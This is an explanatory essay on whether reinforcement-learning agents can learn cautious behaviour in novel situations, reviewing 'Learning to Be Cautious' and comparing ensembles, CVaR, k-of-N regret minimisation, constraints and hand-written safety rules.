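# Learning to Be Cautious: Whether AI Agents Can Learn Conservative Behaviour, and What That Means for Deployed Systems

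## Background: rewards, novelty and two kinds of uncertainty

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program improves its behaviour through trial and error. For such a program, learning to be cautious means working out from its own experience when a situation calls for care and how to act carefully in it. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) introduces the problem with a self-driving car that meets snow for the first time. Snow makes the road more dangerous and also makes it look unlike anything in the car's training. A sensible human driver would slow down, but current learning algorithms give the car no reason to. Engineers could write a rule for snow, but nobody can write one for every hazard in advance, so Mohammedalamen and colleagues want the car to learn to be cautious.

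### Agents, rewards and decision processes

An *agent* is whatever makes the decisions, here the car's driving program. A *state* is the situation the agent faces, such as "right-hand lane, 50 km/h, truck ahead". An *action* is something the agent can do, such as braking. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state, such as "brake whenever the truck is closer than 30 metres". A *reward* is a number that scores a step. The designers might give +1 for each metre travelled and −100 for a collision. Training adjusts the policy to collect more reward, which is the only measure of good and bad behaviour it uses.

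Braking now also changes what the car can earn a few seconds later. A *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much those later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 10 × 0.9² = 8.1. Mohammedalamen and colleagues score a policy π under a reward function r by its expected discounted return:

$$v_r(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \cdots\right]$$

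$R_1$ is the reward that r assigns to the agent's first step under the policy, $R_2$ the reward for its second, and so on without end. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance. The factor (1 − γ) only rescales the total, so that an agent earning 1 at every step forever scores 1 instead of 1/(1 − γ).

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, the probability of starting in each state, and the discount factor, together with a reward function that scores each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. Backgammon is an example, since how the players reached a position does not affect those probabilities.

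A *contextual bandit* is the one-step version of an MDP. The agent sees an input, picks an action and collects a reward, and its choice doesn't affect the next input. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives online advertising as an application, where the web page is the input and the choice of advertisement is the action. A contextual bandit corresponds to γ = 0 in the formula above, so only the first reward counts. Most of the tests in *Learning to Be Cautious* are contextual bandits, but the driving test needs a full MDP.

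Mohammedalamen and colleagues divide the agent's world into two MDPs. In the familiar one, the agent acts and receives rewards. In the novel one, it meets situations absent from the first, and the researchers define no reward. Since they can't score the agent by reward there, they judge how cautious its behaviour is. They cite Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), *Novelty or Surprise?*, for the idea of novelty. Something is novel if the agent has never experienced it, and surprising if it contradicts what the agent expected. Snow in July would surprise a driver from Edmonton, but it wouldn't be novel because the driver has seen snow before.

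### Learning that stops at deployment

How much an agent's first encounter with a new situation matters depends on whether the agent can learn from it. Under *train-and-deploy*, an agent learns from rewards in a training environment and is then deployed with a frozen policy and no further rewards. Under *continual learning*, the agent keeps receiving rewards and updating its policy for as long as it runs. Mohammedalamen and colleagues address train-and-deploy because it is the most common approach for current AI systems.

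In *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue against this practice, which they call "train-then-fix", but agree that it dominates. Their examples include AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and learned controllers for stratospheric balloons and for tokamaks, a type of experimental fusion reactor. In each case, engineers trained the policy extensively before deployment and then held it fixed.

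If a car's policy is frozen after training on dry roads, skidding on one snowy bend won't make it slow down for the next, because the policy can't learn from the skid. Its behaviour in snow has to come from its training on dry roads. Mohammedalamen and colleagues therefore ask about the agent's "zero-shot" behaviour, meaning what it does in an unfamiliar situation without any chance to learn from it.

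Feedback can also be missing for ordinary reasons. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, describe a household robot that learns to water plants from its owners' approval or from moisture sensors. The robot should still water the plants properly when the owners are away, and a sensor for every pot may cost too much.

Behdin and colleagues prefer to let agents keep learning wherever a reliable reward signal survives deployment. Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool that handled over 400 million requests a day, learned from programmers' responses to its suggestions in cycles of about two hours or less. As a result, it showed 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft deployed a system that used the results of earlier matches to update how it matched drivers to riders, and the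 system brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue. Behdin and colleagues argue that a frozen policy either degrades or needs people to repair it, because the world drifts away from the conditions it was tested in. This is their reply to the objection that a frozen policy is safer because engineers can test it exhaustively.

That is a good reply where change is gradual. It helps less with the first snowfall, because a continual learner also has to act before the reward comes in. A mistake at that point may only waste a moment, as a bad suggestion in a code editor does, but a bad guess on ice can kill someone. Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to settings with a trustworthy reward signal, and they concede that an agent has nothing to learn from when there is no reward at all. They also cite the first version of *Learning to Be Cautious* as evidence that training can prepare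 an agent for observations it has never had.

### Chance and ignorance

Suppose someone hands you a die. Even if you knew it was fair, you could not say which face would come up next. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty (from the Latin *alea*, dice), which comes from chance in the world, and more throws do not reduce it. You may also wonder whether the die is loaded. This is *epistemic* uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge), which comes from your ignorance, and a few hundred throws would remove most of it.

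The same probability can express either kind of uncertainty. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". A person who speaks no Swahili might put both at fifty-fifty, but they could look up the word in a dictionary, while no such source could tell them how the coin will land. Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge that the distinction may be irrelevant to someone who has to answer immediately. It matters when the decision-maker can refuse, wait or look for more information, which are the options a cautious agent would want to use.

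An agent that accounts only for the risk from chance can still be reckless in unfamiliar situations. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small simulated driving task. A short route to the target crosses three hazard cells. It earns a higher reward on average than a safe detour, but about 27% of drives along it end in a crash. The agent cannot practise, so it plans from a fixed record with only a limited number of visits to each hazard cell.

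One of their agents estimates each cell's crash rate from the record and then gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. If the record contains no crash, the agent estimates a rate of zero, has no bad outcome to weigh, and drives into the hazard. But a record without crashes is weak evidence that a cell is safe. A crash rate of 10% in each of three cells would produce the 27% figure (1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27), yet five visits to one such cell would pass without a crash 59% of the time. Another agent keeps the whole range of crash rates that fit the record reasonably well and plans for the bad end of that range. It never crashed, however few visits the record held. Löhr and colleagues designed this map to show the difference between the agents, so it cannot show how often the problem arises in practice, but any agent that has not yet seen an accident could make the same mistake.

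An agent that is averse to randomness can also avoid things it understands well. Mohammedalamen and colleagues object to standard risk-sensitive methods for this reason, since these methods steer away from all random outcomes, familiar or not. A car trained this way might avoid a well-known street because its traffic lights cause unpredictable delays. The same methods have no effect when nothing is random. For example, the rewards in the basic image task of *Learning to Be Cautious* are deterministic, so an agent averse only to randomness would behave like an ordinary one there.

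Löhr and colleagues would make an agent averse to both unfamiliar situations and known risks. Once the agent's data include enough crashes on the shortcut, it is no longer ignorant of the danger, and only its aversion to known risk keeps it off that route. A safe car presumably needs both kinds of aversion. *Learning to Be Cautious* deals only with aversion to the unfamiliar.

The two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate than in the die example. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that even a coin toss becomes more predictable if you know the coin's full physical state, so what counts as chance depends on the model in use. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, find that the published definitions contradict one another.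 Their example is essentially a learner who has concluded that a coin lands either always heads or always tails. This learner has the maximum epistemic uncertainty if the term means disagreement between the remaining possibilities, but almost none if it means the number of possibilities left.

Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. This matters little in a test environment without randomness, where all uncertainty comes from ignorance. In a noisy environment, an agent could mistake ordinary randomness for unfamiliarity and be cautious in the wrong situations.

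### A working definition of caution

Mohammedalamen and colleagues define caution as risk aversion towards the epistemic uncertainty that remains after the agent has interacted with its environment many times. They intend the definition to capture three things people commonly do in unfamiliar settings: seek extra oversight when it is available, prefer the option whose outcome they are sure of when several look about equally promising, and prefer situations in which mistakes have milder consequences. For the car in the snow, that could mean handing control to a human, staying on the ploughed main road, or slowing down.

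This sense of caution is narrower than the everyday one. It excludes a gambler who turns down a bet at known odds and a driver who keeps to the speed limit on a dry, familiar road. Mohammedalamen and colleagues narrow it further by considering only uncertainty about rewards. They assume that the agent already knows how its actions move it from one state to another. That is a serious restriction for their opening example, because much of what a driver needs to learn about snow is how far the car will slide.

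### Ensembles and the worst fraction of outcomes

To act on this definition, an agent needs to estimate how uncertain it is about the rewards it faces. A *reward model* is a learned function that predicts the reward of an action in a given state. A model trained on dry roads will also predict rewards on snowy roads, but those predictions may be useless. Many reward models can fit the dry-road data equally well and still predict different rewards on snow.

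An *ensemble* is a set of many models trained separately on the same data. Engineers start each neural network from different random values and shuffle the examples differently each time. The networks' predictions tend to match on familiar inputs and spread out on novel ones, so the spread serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. Mohammedalamen and colleagues treat each network as one sample from a belief about what the rewards might be, because computing such a belief exactly is usually intractable for data as complicated as images.

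The agent then needs a way to choose when the models disagree. Suppose that ten reward models score three options on a snowy road. For driving fast, eight predict a reward of 10 and two predict −20. For driving slowly, nine predict 3 and one predicts −2. For stopping, all ten predict 0. (The numbers are invented.)

| Option | Average of all ten | Average of the two worst | Single worst |
|---|---|---|---|
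| Drive fast | 4 | −20 | −20 |
| Drive slowly | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the average drives fast. A *worst-case objective* picks the option whose single worst score is highest, so the agent stops, and one pessimistic model out of ten was enough to stop it. The middle column is the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which is the average over the worst fraction of outcomes, here the worst fifth. By that measure the agent drives slowly. With N predicted rewards sorted from lowest to highest, the CVaR for the worst k of them is

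$$\text{CVaR}_{k/N} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R^{(i)}$$

Löhr and colleagues give the same formula for losses, averaging the largest ones. Setting k = N gives the ordinary average, and a small k with a large N comes close to the worst case. The k-of-N algorithm in *Learning to Be Cautious* is based on this measure.

CVaR can express either kind of aversion, depending on what the outcomes are. It expresses aversion to chance when applied to the possible results of a gamble with known odds. When applied to an ensemble's predictions, as in the table, it expresses aversion to the unfamiliar, but only to the extent that those predictions reflect unfamiliarity. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) warned in a footnote to the first version of the paper against equating caution with robustness to epistemic uncertainty, because whether a robust policy is cautious depends on the beliefs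 behind it. For example, if all ten models had predicted 10 for driving fast on snow, driving fast would come out best in every column of the table.

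## Why caution should be learned, and the case for written rules

Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning starts with a person who writes down what the agent must not do. Mohammedalamen and colleagues want the agent to learn caution instead, and their argument runs roughly like this:

1. In an open and changing environment, nobody can list every hazard in advance.
2. The right cautious act differs from task to task, and sometimes from one moment to the next.
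3. Hand-written safety information will therefore contain gaps and errors, and writing it takes more work as tasks grow more complicated.
4. So the agent should use its experience to find out for itself when to be cautious and how.

Few people would dispute that the hazards are too many to list, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had already made this point about agents that run a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation. The argument depends more on the claim that the right cautious act varies with the situation. Stopping is sensible in a snowy car park but dangerous in the fast lane of a snowy motorway. If one response, such as stopping, were safe everywhere, designers could tell the agent to use it whenever it was in doubt, and unlisted hazards would matter much less.

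### Why ordinary training does not produce caution

Mohammedalamen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple task. The agent sees a handwritten digit and picks one of eleven actions. Ten of them stand for the digits 0 to 9 and earn a reward of 1 if the digit matches the picture and 0 otherwise. The eleventh always earns 0.25. After training, the agent sees a picture of an ankle boot. No digit is correct, so the sensible choice is the eleventh action.

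An agent that maximises reward predicts what each action will pay and takes the highest prediction. It has never seen a boot, so its ten predictions for the digits are little better than guesses. Yet only one of them has to come out above 0.25 for the agent to pass over the eleventh action. Suppose each guess had an independent 20% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one did would be

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

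The 20% is invented, and real predictions are not independent, but the effect is strong in practice. A single network trained on digits chose the sure reward for fewer than 2% of clothing pictures.

Aversion to chance makes no difference in a task without randomness, and it may not help much in noisy environments either. Some methods apply CVaR to an agent's results in one fixed training environment. Ying and colleagues (2022) tested such a method in altered environments, and Mohammedalamen and colleagues interpret the results as showing that it induced little caution.

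Gathering more information before acting is another familiar form of caution. In a classic problem from the 1990s, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and the agent can listen before it opens one. Listening works because the agent already knows what the sounds mean. Mohammedalamen and colleagues point out that their agent's situation is different, because it already sees the boot clearly and looking for longer won't reveal what reward any action would bring.

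### Constraints and designated safe actions

The standard way to build safety into an agent is a *constrained MDP*, which adds a limit to the usual goal of collecting reward:

$$\max_\pi \; v_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_c(\pi) \le d$$

Here c is a cost function that scores how unsafe each step is, and d is the total cost the designers will tolerate. For a car, c might be 1 whenever the car passes within a metre of a pedestrian and 0 otherwise. Setting d = 0 would rule out such passes. The agent can learn by trial and error how to stay within the limit, but a person has to write c and choose d. If nobody gives skidding a cost, the limit does not restrict it. Some methods reward behaviour that designers have defined as safe, but these also depend on the designers anticipating each hazard. Mohammedalamen and colleagues accept that an expert can produce a cautious policy through constraints,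 but they object that the agent has not learned the caution.

A simpler option is to designate a safe action. In the picture task, a designer could mark the eleventh action as safe and tell the agent to use it whenever the picture isn't a digit or no other action stands out. Mohammedalamen and colleagues concede that this would be easy and effective in this task, but object that safety depends heavily on the task and that the burden on designers grows in complicated tasks, where guarantees would be most useful.

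One of the paper's later tasks shows how a designated action can go wrong. The agent can ask for help, but asking helps only while a signal shows that help is available. Otherwise it earns the worst reward in the task, so a standing instruction to ask for help when unsure would do harm whenever the signal is off. A designer could add "if the signal is on", which would take a minute for a task this small. The objection to written rules is strong only when such exceptions arise faster than people can think of them, and a small task can't show that.

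### Knowing that a situation is new

A *novelty detector* flags inputs that look too different from the training data. It can flag the snowy road as new, but to choose well the agent would also have to compare how badly braking, steering or carrying on slowly could turn out, and the detector doesn't predict that. So a designer has to choose a fallback in advance, such as "brake if the scene is unfamiliar". That fallback works for a cardboard box in the road but may cause a spin on ice.

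*Knows What It Knows* (KWIK; Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) gives a more refined version of the idea. A KWIK learner receives inputs one at a time. For each, it must either predict the output to within a set accuracy ε or answer "I don't know", after which it observes the output, perhaps with some noise. The probability of any inaccurate prediction during the whole run must stay below a small number δ, and the number of "I don't know" answers must stay below a fixed bound.

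The KWIK example is a bar with a group of regulars. One of them starts a fight whenever present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. The learner sees who has come in and has to predict whether a fight will break out. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. The learner keeps every pair that fits the evenings so far. If all the remaining pairs give the same prediction, it makes that prediction. Otherwise it answers "I don't know", and the outcome rules out at least one pair, so it gives that answer at most 89 times. A learner that memorised the outcome for every possible crowd could give it 1,024 times. An ensemble also relies on disagreement among candidates, but it samples a few of them, while the KWIK learner checks them all.

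The ban on mistakes can force a learner to say "don't know" very often. Suppose an output is "yes" exactly when certain features out of 40 are all present, and the learner must find out which. A learner that is allowed to guess can do this with at most 41 mistakes. A KWIK learner may have to say "don't know" on the order of 2²⁰ times, or about a million. If each of those became a call to a human operator, nobody would use the system.

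KWIK also doesn't specify what the agent should do after it answers "I don't know", and its original use was nearly the opposite of caution. In another example from Li and colleagues, an agent looks for the lowest-cost of three routes. After one trip along the middle route, it can work out the cost of the bottom route by subtraction, but the top route includes a stretch whose cost it can't deduce. Li and colleagues have the agent provisionally assume that this stretch has zero cost, so that it tries the top route, which turns out to have the lowest cost. This is a good policy when the worst outcome is a slightly longer trip, but it would be dangerous in a car, which would drive onto ice to learn what ice is like.

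Mohammedalamen and colleagues therefore treat KWIK as a way to tell familiar situations from novel ones, which would still leave a person to hand-craft the cautious response. KWIK is also a poor practical fit for an agent whose policy is frozen at deployment, because a KWIK learner improves by observing an output after each "don't know", and the frozen agent gets no such correction.

### Rules that block an action

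Designers can check every action before the agent carries it out, instead of waiting for a flag. Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022), in *Don't do it*, did this with symbolic rules in five simple video games. In a road-crossing game, one rule amounts to "if a car is close and directly above you, do not move up". When the agent picks a move that breaks a rule, the program replaces it with a random move that breaks none. If every move breaks a rule, the agent makes one of those moves anyway.

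The rules reduced deaths during training in all five games, and the agents also scored higher. The best score in *Ms. Pac-Man* rose from 2,780 to 3,820 when the rules covered every move. Nikonova and colleagues chose games in which a player has to stay safe to do well, so the higher scores may not carry over to tasks where safety and reward conflict. The rules also prevent only dangers one step ahead, so a player in *Ms. Pac-Man* can still enter a corridor that is safe now but has no exit three moves later.

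A person wrote these rules by hand, which Nikonova and colleagues call cumbersome. In a short experiment on the road-crossing game, they trained a simple classifier to tell safe states from unsafe ones, and it worked almost as well as the hand-written rules. So a person doesn't have to write the rule that overrides the agent. But the classifier needed examples of unsafe states, and it can't recognise a hazard that appears in none of them, just as hand-written rules miss a hazard the engineer forgot.

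Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, combine a written requirement with a safety margin that the agent adjusts as it learns. The requirement is a logical formula such as

$$\Diamond\,\text{target} \;\land\; \Box\,\neg\,\text{unsafe}$$

which means "eventually reach the target, and never enter an unsafe state". They call the margin *safe padding* and compare it to the way a trainee helicopter pilot first lifts off a few centimetres and lands again, then hovers for longer as the controls become familiar.

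The agent can see which nearby states are unsafe, and it keeps an estimate of where each of its actions will take it. From these it computes, for action a in state s, a pessimistic estimate of the risk over the next few steps:

$$U(s,a) = 1 - \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,u(s')$$

P(s,a,s′) is the estimated probability that the action leads to state s′, and u(s′) is the estimated probability of staying safe from s′ if the agent makes the worst possible choices. The agent may not take any action whose risk reaches a threshold. In states it has rarely visited, it looks further ahead and considers only the least risky actions. With more visits, it looks less far ahead and considers more actions, so the region it may explore grows.

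Hasanbeig and colleagues tested the method on a slippery grid where 15% of moves did not go as intended, though the agent initially believed that all of them would. The padding cut the share of training episodes that ended in an unsafe state from 36.48% to zero. In a version of *Pac-Man* with a difficult starting position, it cut the failure rate from 52.69% to 10.77%.

These are large improvements, but they rest on much human input. Someone has to write the formula, label the unsafe states, give the agent its first estimate of how it moves, decide how far it can see, and set the risk threshold. On the slippery grid, Hasanbeig and colleagues deliberately set the threshold at 0.82, close to the 85% chance that a move goes as intended. They add that designers who don't know the environment should set it conservatively. Designers whose car is about to drive in snow for the first time would be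 in that position.

The agent with safe padding receives labels for what is dangerous and learns what its actions do, whereas the agent in Mohammedalamen and colleagues' problem already knows how its actions move it around and has to infer what might be bad.

### What rules do well

Written rules have advantages that the argument for learned caution doesn't address. An engineer can read a rule such as "do not move up if a car is directly above you", which nobody can do with a neural network. The engineer can also test the rule in thousands of simulated crossings and install it so that it applies whatever the agent has learned.

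Rules also work before anyone has come to harm. Nikonova and colleagues argue that a large penalty for collisions doesn't give the same protection, because an agent has to collide before the penalty can teach it anything, and in the real world one collision may be too many. When they tried a penalty in the road-crossing game, the agent did no better than one that received no penalty.

In many projects, a written rule is enough. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a robot helicopter with a hard-coded routine that takes over and climbs whenever the helicopter gets too close to the ground. The designers know what a crash is and how to avoid one, so there is little reason to make the helicopter learn this.

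*Absolutist AI* (2023) defends the stronger position that AI systems should have absolute prohibitions on some extremely harmful acts. If an agent picks up a dangerous habit because its simulator differed from the real world, a prohibition may still stop it from acting on that habit. It also lets the agent keep exploring after deployment without learning from catastrophes. The agent loses little by never trying such harmful acts or learning their effects, because they are almost never the best choice. This seems right for acts that people can name and a program can recognise. The boundary is harder to draw for a rule such as "do not drive too fast for the conditions", because the difficulty is in judging the conditions.

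People can also write the rules and leave their application to a learned model. *RePolicy* (2026) trains a language model to pick which written safety policy applies to an AI agent's recorded actions and then judge whether those actions were safe. On average over six benchmarks, it detected unsafe behaviour better than the systems it was compared with. The method helps when a relevant policy exists and is hard to find among many. Cases where two policies conflict remain unsolved.

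### Learning from careful people

An agent might also learn what to be careful about by watching careful people. Young animals do something like this when they learn to fear a predator from a parent's reaction, without seeing an attack. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (Hanslope and Aitchison, 2023) applies the idea to *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program infers the rewards that would explain an expert's choices.

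The usual difficulty is that many different rewards explain the same choices. An expert who walks around a cliff might be avoiding a loss of 20 points or a loss of 1,000, and the path could look the same. The expert's degree of care can distinguish the two. In a game Hanslope and Aitchison built, a player crosses a four-by-six grid beside a cliff, and moves sometimes go in a random direction. The player can choose how careful to be. At carefulness level c, a move goes as intended with probability 1 − 2⁻ᶜ, so each extra level halves the chance of a slip, and the player gives up the same number of points for each level.

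A simplified version shows how care reveals the stakes. Suppose every slip leads over the cliff and loses L points, and each level of care costs 1 point. A sensible player chooses c to minimise

$$c + L \cdot 2^{-c}$$

A player should go up to level c only if L is at least 2ᶜ, and stop there only if L is at most 2ᶜ⁺¹. An observer can therefore infer from where a player stops how many points the player thinks a fall would lose, without seeing anyone fall. Stopping at level 3 implies between 8 and 16 points, and stopping at level 9 implies between 512 and 1,024.

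In the experiments, a standard method that ignored carefulness found the cliff from 10,000 simulated games but greatly underestimated how bad a fall was. A method that included carefulness captured the severity from ten games by a human player, though the rewards it inferred varied a good deal from cell to cell. The player was one of the two researchers and understood the game well. Players also signalled their care by holding down a key for longer. A robot watching a factory worker would have to infer care from something like slower movement, which could equally mean that the worker is tired. Hanslope and Aitchison leave that inference to future work.

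Learning from demonstrations is a middle position between written rules and learned caution. Nobody has to describe the hazard, which helps when people know how to handle a danger but would struggle to define it. However, someone must recognise the danger and respond to it while the agent is watching. The agent must still extrapolate when it meets a hazard that no demonstrator has faced.

### How far the argument goes

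The argument for learned caution shows that written rules are insufficient, but they may still be necessary. The helicopter's altitude routine is just as useful when some other hazard has no routine, and an incomplete list of prohibitions still prevents the actions on it.

A learning agent also won't necessarily fill the gaps in the rules. An engineer might forget to write a rule for black ice, and a car trained on wet roads might treat it as a wet road and keep its speed, because the two look much alike. Mohammedalamen and colleagues' method can respond to an unlisted hazard only if the agent's reward models disagree about it. The hazards that people forget surely overlap with those that are unfamiliar to a neural network, but the argument doesn't show by how much.

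Learned beliefs are prone to error, just as hand-written information is. An engineer who finds a faulty rule can usually correct it without changing the others. If an ensemble is confidently wrong about snow, fixing it probably requires more data and retraining, and the fault may go unnoticed until the car is on the road. The designers also still decide how much caution the learning agent applies.

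Mohammedalamen and colleagues compare their agent with agents that simply maximise reward, so their experiments show that learned caution improves on no caution. They don't test it against competent hand-written rules. A fair test would have one team write rules for an environment and another train a learning agent, then expose both agents to hazards that neither team had seen. It should also include an agent that combines the two approaches, since designers can prohibit the disasters they can name and leave the agent to learn caution about the rest.

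## How an agent can turn reward uncertainty into caution

The algorithm in *Learning to Be Cautious* searches for a cautious policy without being given the safe actions in advance. It uses an ensemble of reward models to represent the agent's uncertainty about rewards. A planning method called k-of-N counterfactual regret minimisation then looks for a policy that would still do reasonably well if the more pessimistic models were right.

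### The steps

Consider the picture task again, with ten digit actions and an eleventh, "help", that always earns 0.25. The procedure of Mohammedalamen and colleagues runs like this:

1. Train many neural networks, each from different starting weights, to predict rewards from the digit pictures.
2. Take a new picture, such as the ankle boot, and start from an arbitrary policy, for example one that picks all eleven actions equally often.
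3. Draw N networks at random. Each predicts a reward for every action.
4. Calculate what the current policy would earn under each network's predictions, and keep the k networks under which it would earn least.
5. Average the predictions of those k networks, which gives one pessimistic reward per action.
6. For each action, take its pessimistic reward and subtract what the current policy earns on the same figures. The difference is the action's *regret*: how much better the agent would have done by choosing that action every time.
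7. Add the regrets to a running total for each action. The next policy chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals.
8. Return to step 3 with a fresh draw of networks.

Write $\bar r_t(a)$ for the pessimistic reward of action a in round t, and $\pi_t(a)$ for the probability that the current policy chooses it. The regret in step 6 is then

$$\rho_t(a) = \bar r_t(a) - \sum_b \pi_t(b)\,\bar r_t(b)$$

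and the update in step 7, known as *regret matching*, is

$$\pi_{T+1}(a) = \frac{\max(0, R_T(a))}{\sum_b \max(0, R_T(b))}, \qquad R_T(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t(a)$$

An action with a total of 3 is three times as likely to be chosen as one with a total of 1, and an action with a negative total is not chosen. If no total is positive, the policy can go back to choosing each action with equal probability.

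The caution comes from step 4, which depends on the current policy. Suppose the policy has come to favour "7" for the boot. The networks that predict little reward for "7" are now the worst ones for that policy, so the next update uses their predictions and moves the policy away from "7". The policy keeps favouring an action only if the action still does well under the networks that predict the least reward for it.

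During these rounds, the agent receives no new rewards and the trained networks don't change, so it is only working out how to act on predictions it already has. This fits the train-and-deploy setting, although the agent makes a new calculation for new pictures instead of applying one fixed rule. In step 4, it can rank the networks on a single picture or on a whole collection. Ranking on a collection weakens the effect, because a network that predicts low rewards for one boot may predict high rewards for the next shirt.

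### Why the help action stays certain

The method would be useless if the networks disagreed about every action. A network's last layer predicts the reward of action a by weighting the features h(x) that its earlier layers extract from picture x, and then adding a constant:

$$\hat r_a(x) = w_a \cdot h(x) + b_a$$

Help earned 0.25 on every training picture, so the features are no use for predicting its reward. The simplest fit sets the weights $w_a$ to zero and the constant $b_a$ to 0.25. A network with this fit also predicts 0.25 for the boot, since it multiplies the boot's features by zero.

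That solution doesn't work for "7", which earned 1 on some pictures and 0 on others. Each network has to find features that separate sevens from other digits, and the training data don't constrain how those features respond to a boot. Of two networks that are almost perfect on digits, one might respond to the boot's flat top as if it were the bar of a seven and predict 0.8, while the other relies on a different stroke and predicts 0.

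Mohammedalamen and colleagues made this argument in the first version of the paper, on the condition that training tends to keep weights small. This is common, but in the image tests they set weight decay, the usual explicit penalty on large weights, to zero, so any such tendency had to come from the starting values and the training procedure itself. They did use a small penalty for the networks in the driving test.

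The ensemble's agreement about help is also an extrapolation. If help earned nothing on pictures of clothing, the training pictures wouldn't show this, and the ensemble would still predict a reward of 0.25.

### A worked example

Suppose four models score three actions for one unfamiliar picture. The numbers are invented. The last column gives the expected reward, under each model, of a policy that chooses evenly among the three.

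| | Action A | Action B | Help | Even policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.25 | 0.383 |
| Model 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.317 |
| Model 3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.117 |
| Model 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.183 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An agent that maximises the average picks A, because one model predicts a high reward for it. Under 1-of-4, where only the worst model counts, the best policy is to always choose help. Model 3 predicts less than 0.25 for both A and B, so any policy that sometimes chooses either one earns less than 0.25 under Model 3, while help earns 0.25 under every model. Always choosing help is also best under 2-of-4 and 3-of-4, so in this example the agent prefers A only when all four models count equally.

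The algorithm gets to help in one update. Starting from the even policy, Model 3 is the worst, and the policy's value is 0.117. The regrets under Model 3 are:

- A: 0.0 − 0.117 = −0.117
- B: 0.1 − 0.117 = −0.017
- Help: 0.25 − 0.117 = 0.133

Only help has positive regret, so the next policy always chooses it.

In the next round, the policy always chooses help, which earns 0.25 under all four models, so the models tie for worst. Suppose the program happens to select Model 1. Action A's regret is then 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65, which brings its total regret to 0.533, against 0.133 for help. The third policy therefore chooses A 80% of the time, and its value under the worst model is only 0.05. Model 3 is the worst in every round after that, and A's share falls over the next five rounds to 59%, 44%, 29%, 9% and finally zero.

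Near-ties are common with real networks, though exact ties may be rare. Once the policy always chooses help, every network predicts a reward of almost exactly 0.25 for it. The "worst" network is then whichever one predicts 0.2499, and its predictions for the other actions could be anything. A single policy from the run can therefore be bad, and the theoretical guarantee applies to the whole sequence of policies.

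The pseudocode in the published paper differs slightly from the update used here. It adds only positive regrets to the totals, so an action's total never falls. In the example, A's share would rise to 83% and then fall more slowly. The proofs rely on ordinary regret matching, which also adds negative regrets.

The same arithmetic keeps the agent from being cautious about everything. For a clear picture of a seven, the networks might predict 0.98, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.96 for the action "7". Even the lowest of these is far above 0.25, so the cautious agent answers "7", as an ordinary one would.

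### A game against an adversary

Chen and Bowling developed the k-of-N method in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization* (2012), before it was used with neural networks. They developed it for decisions such as choosing a medical treatment from limited trial data, where the treatment that works best on average may still work badly for a substantial minority of patients.

One alternative is to plan for the worst case, but this ignores how unlikely the worst case may be. Another is to maximise a percentile, such as the result that the policy achieves for at least 90% of patients. This is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm can solve every large instance in reasonable time. Chen and Bowling instead looked for risk measures that a computer can optimise efficiently for any form of uncertainty it can sample from.

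They described their measure as a game in which chance deals N possible worlds, an adversary keeps the k worst for the player, and chance picks one of those k. The player must act without knowing which one was picked. A k-of-N robust policy is one that does as well as possible against this adversary. The adversary would need a plan for every possible set of N worlds, and there may be infinitely many sets, but the computer never has to store those plans. It deals N worlds, ranks them by how well the current policy does in each, and takes the bottom k, which is step 4 of the algorithm.

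Randomising can help because there is an adversary. Without the help action in the example, always choosing A earns 0 under Model 3, and always choosing B earns 0 under Model 1. Choosing B 90% of the time and A 10% of the time earns 0.09 under both, and more under the other two models. So a robust policy can hedge between actions when none of them is safe.

The values of k and N matter as well as their ratio. Both 1-of-5 and 10-of-50 keep the worst fifth of each sample, but a smaller sample represents the full range of possibilities less accurately. The worst of five random draws falls in the true worst fifth only 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), while on average about 89% of the worst ten of fifty do. As N grows with the ratio fixed, the measure approaches the CVaR, which puts all its weight on the true worst fifth.

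Chen and Bowling saw the difference in a small simulation of diabetes care, where a patient chose an insulin dose at each of three meals. They tested the policies on more than 10,000 sampled versions of the problem. The 10-of-50 policy did slightly better than the 1-of-5 policy in the worst fifth of versions but gave up more in the favourable ones.

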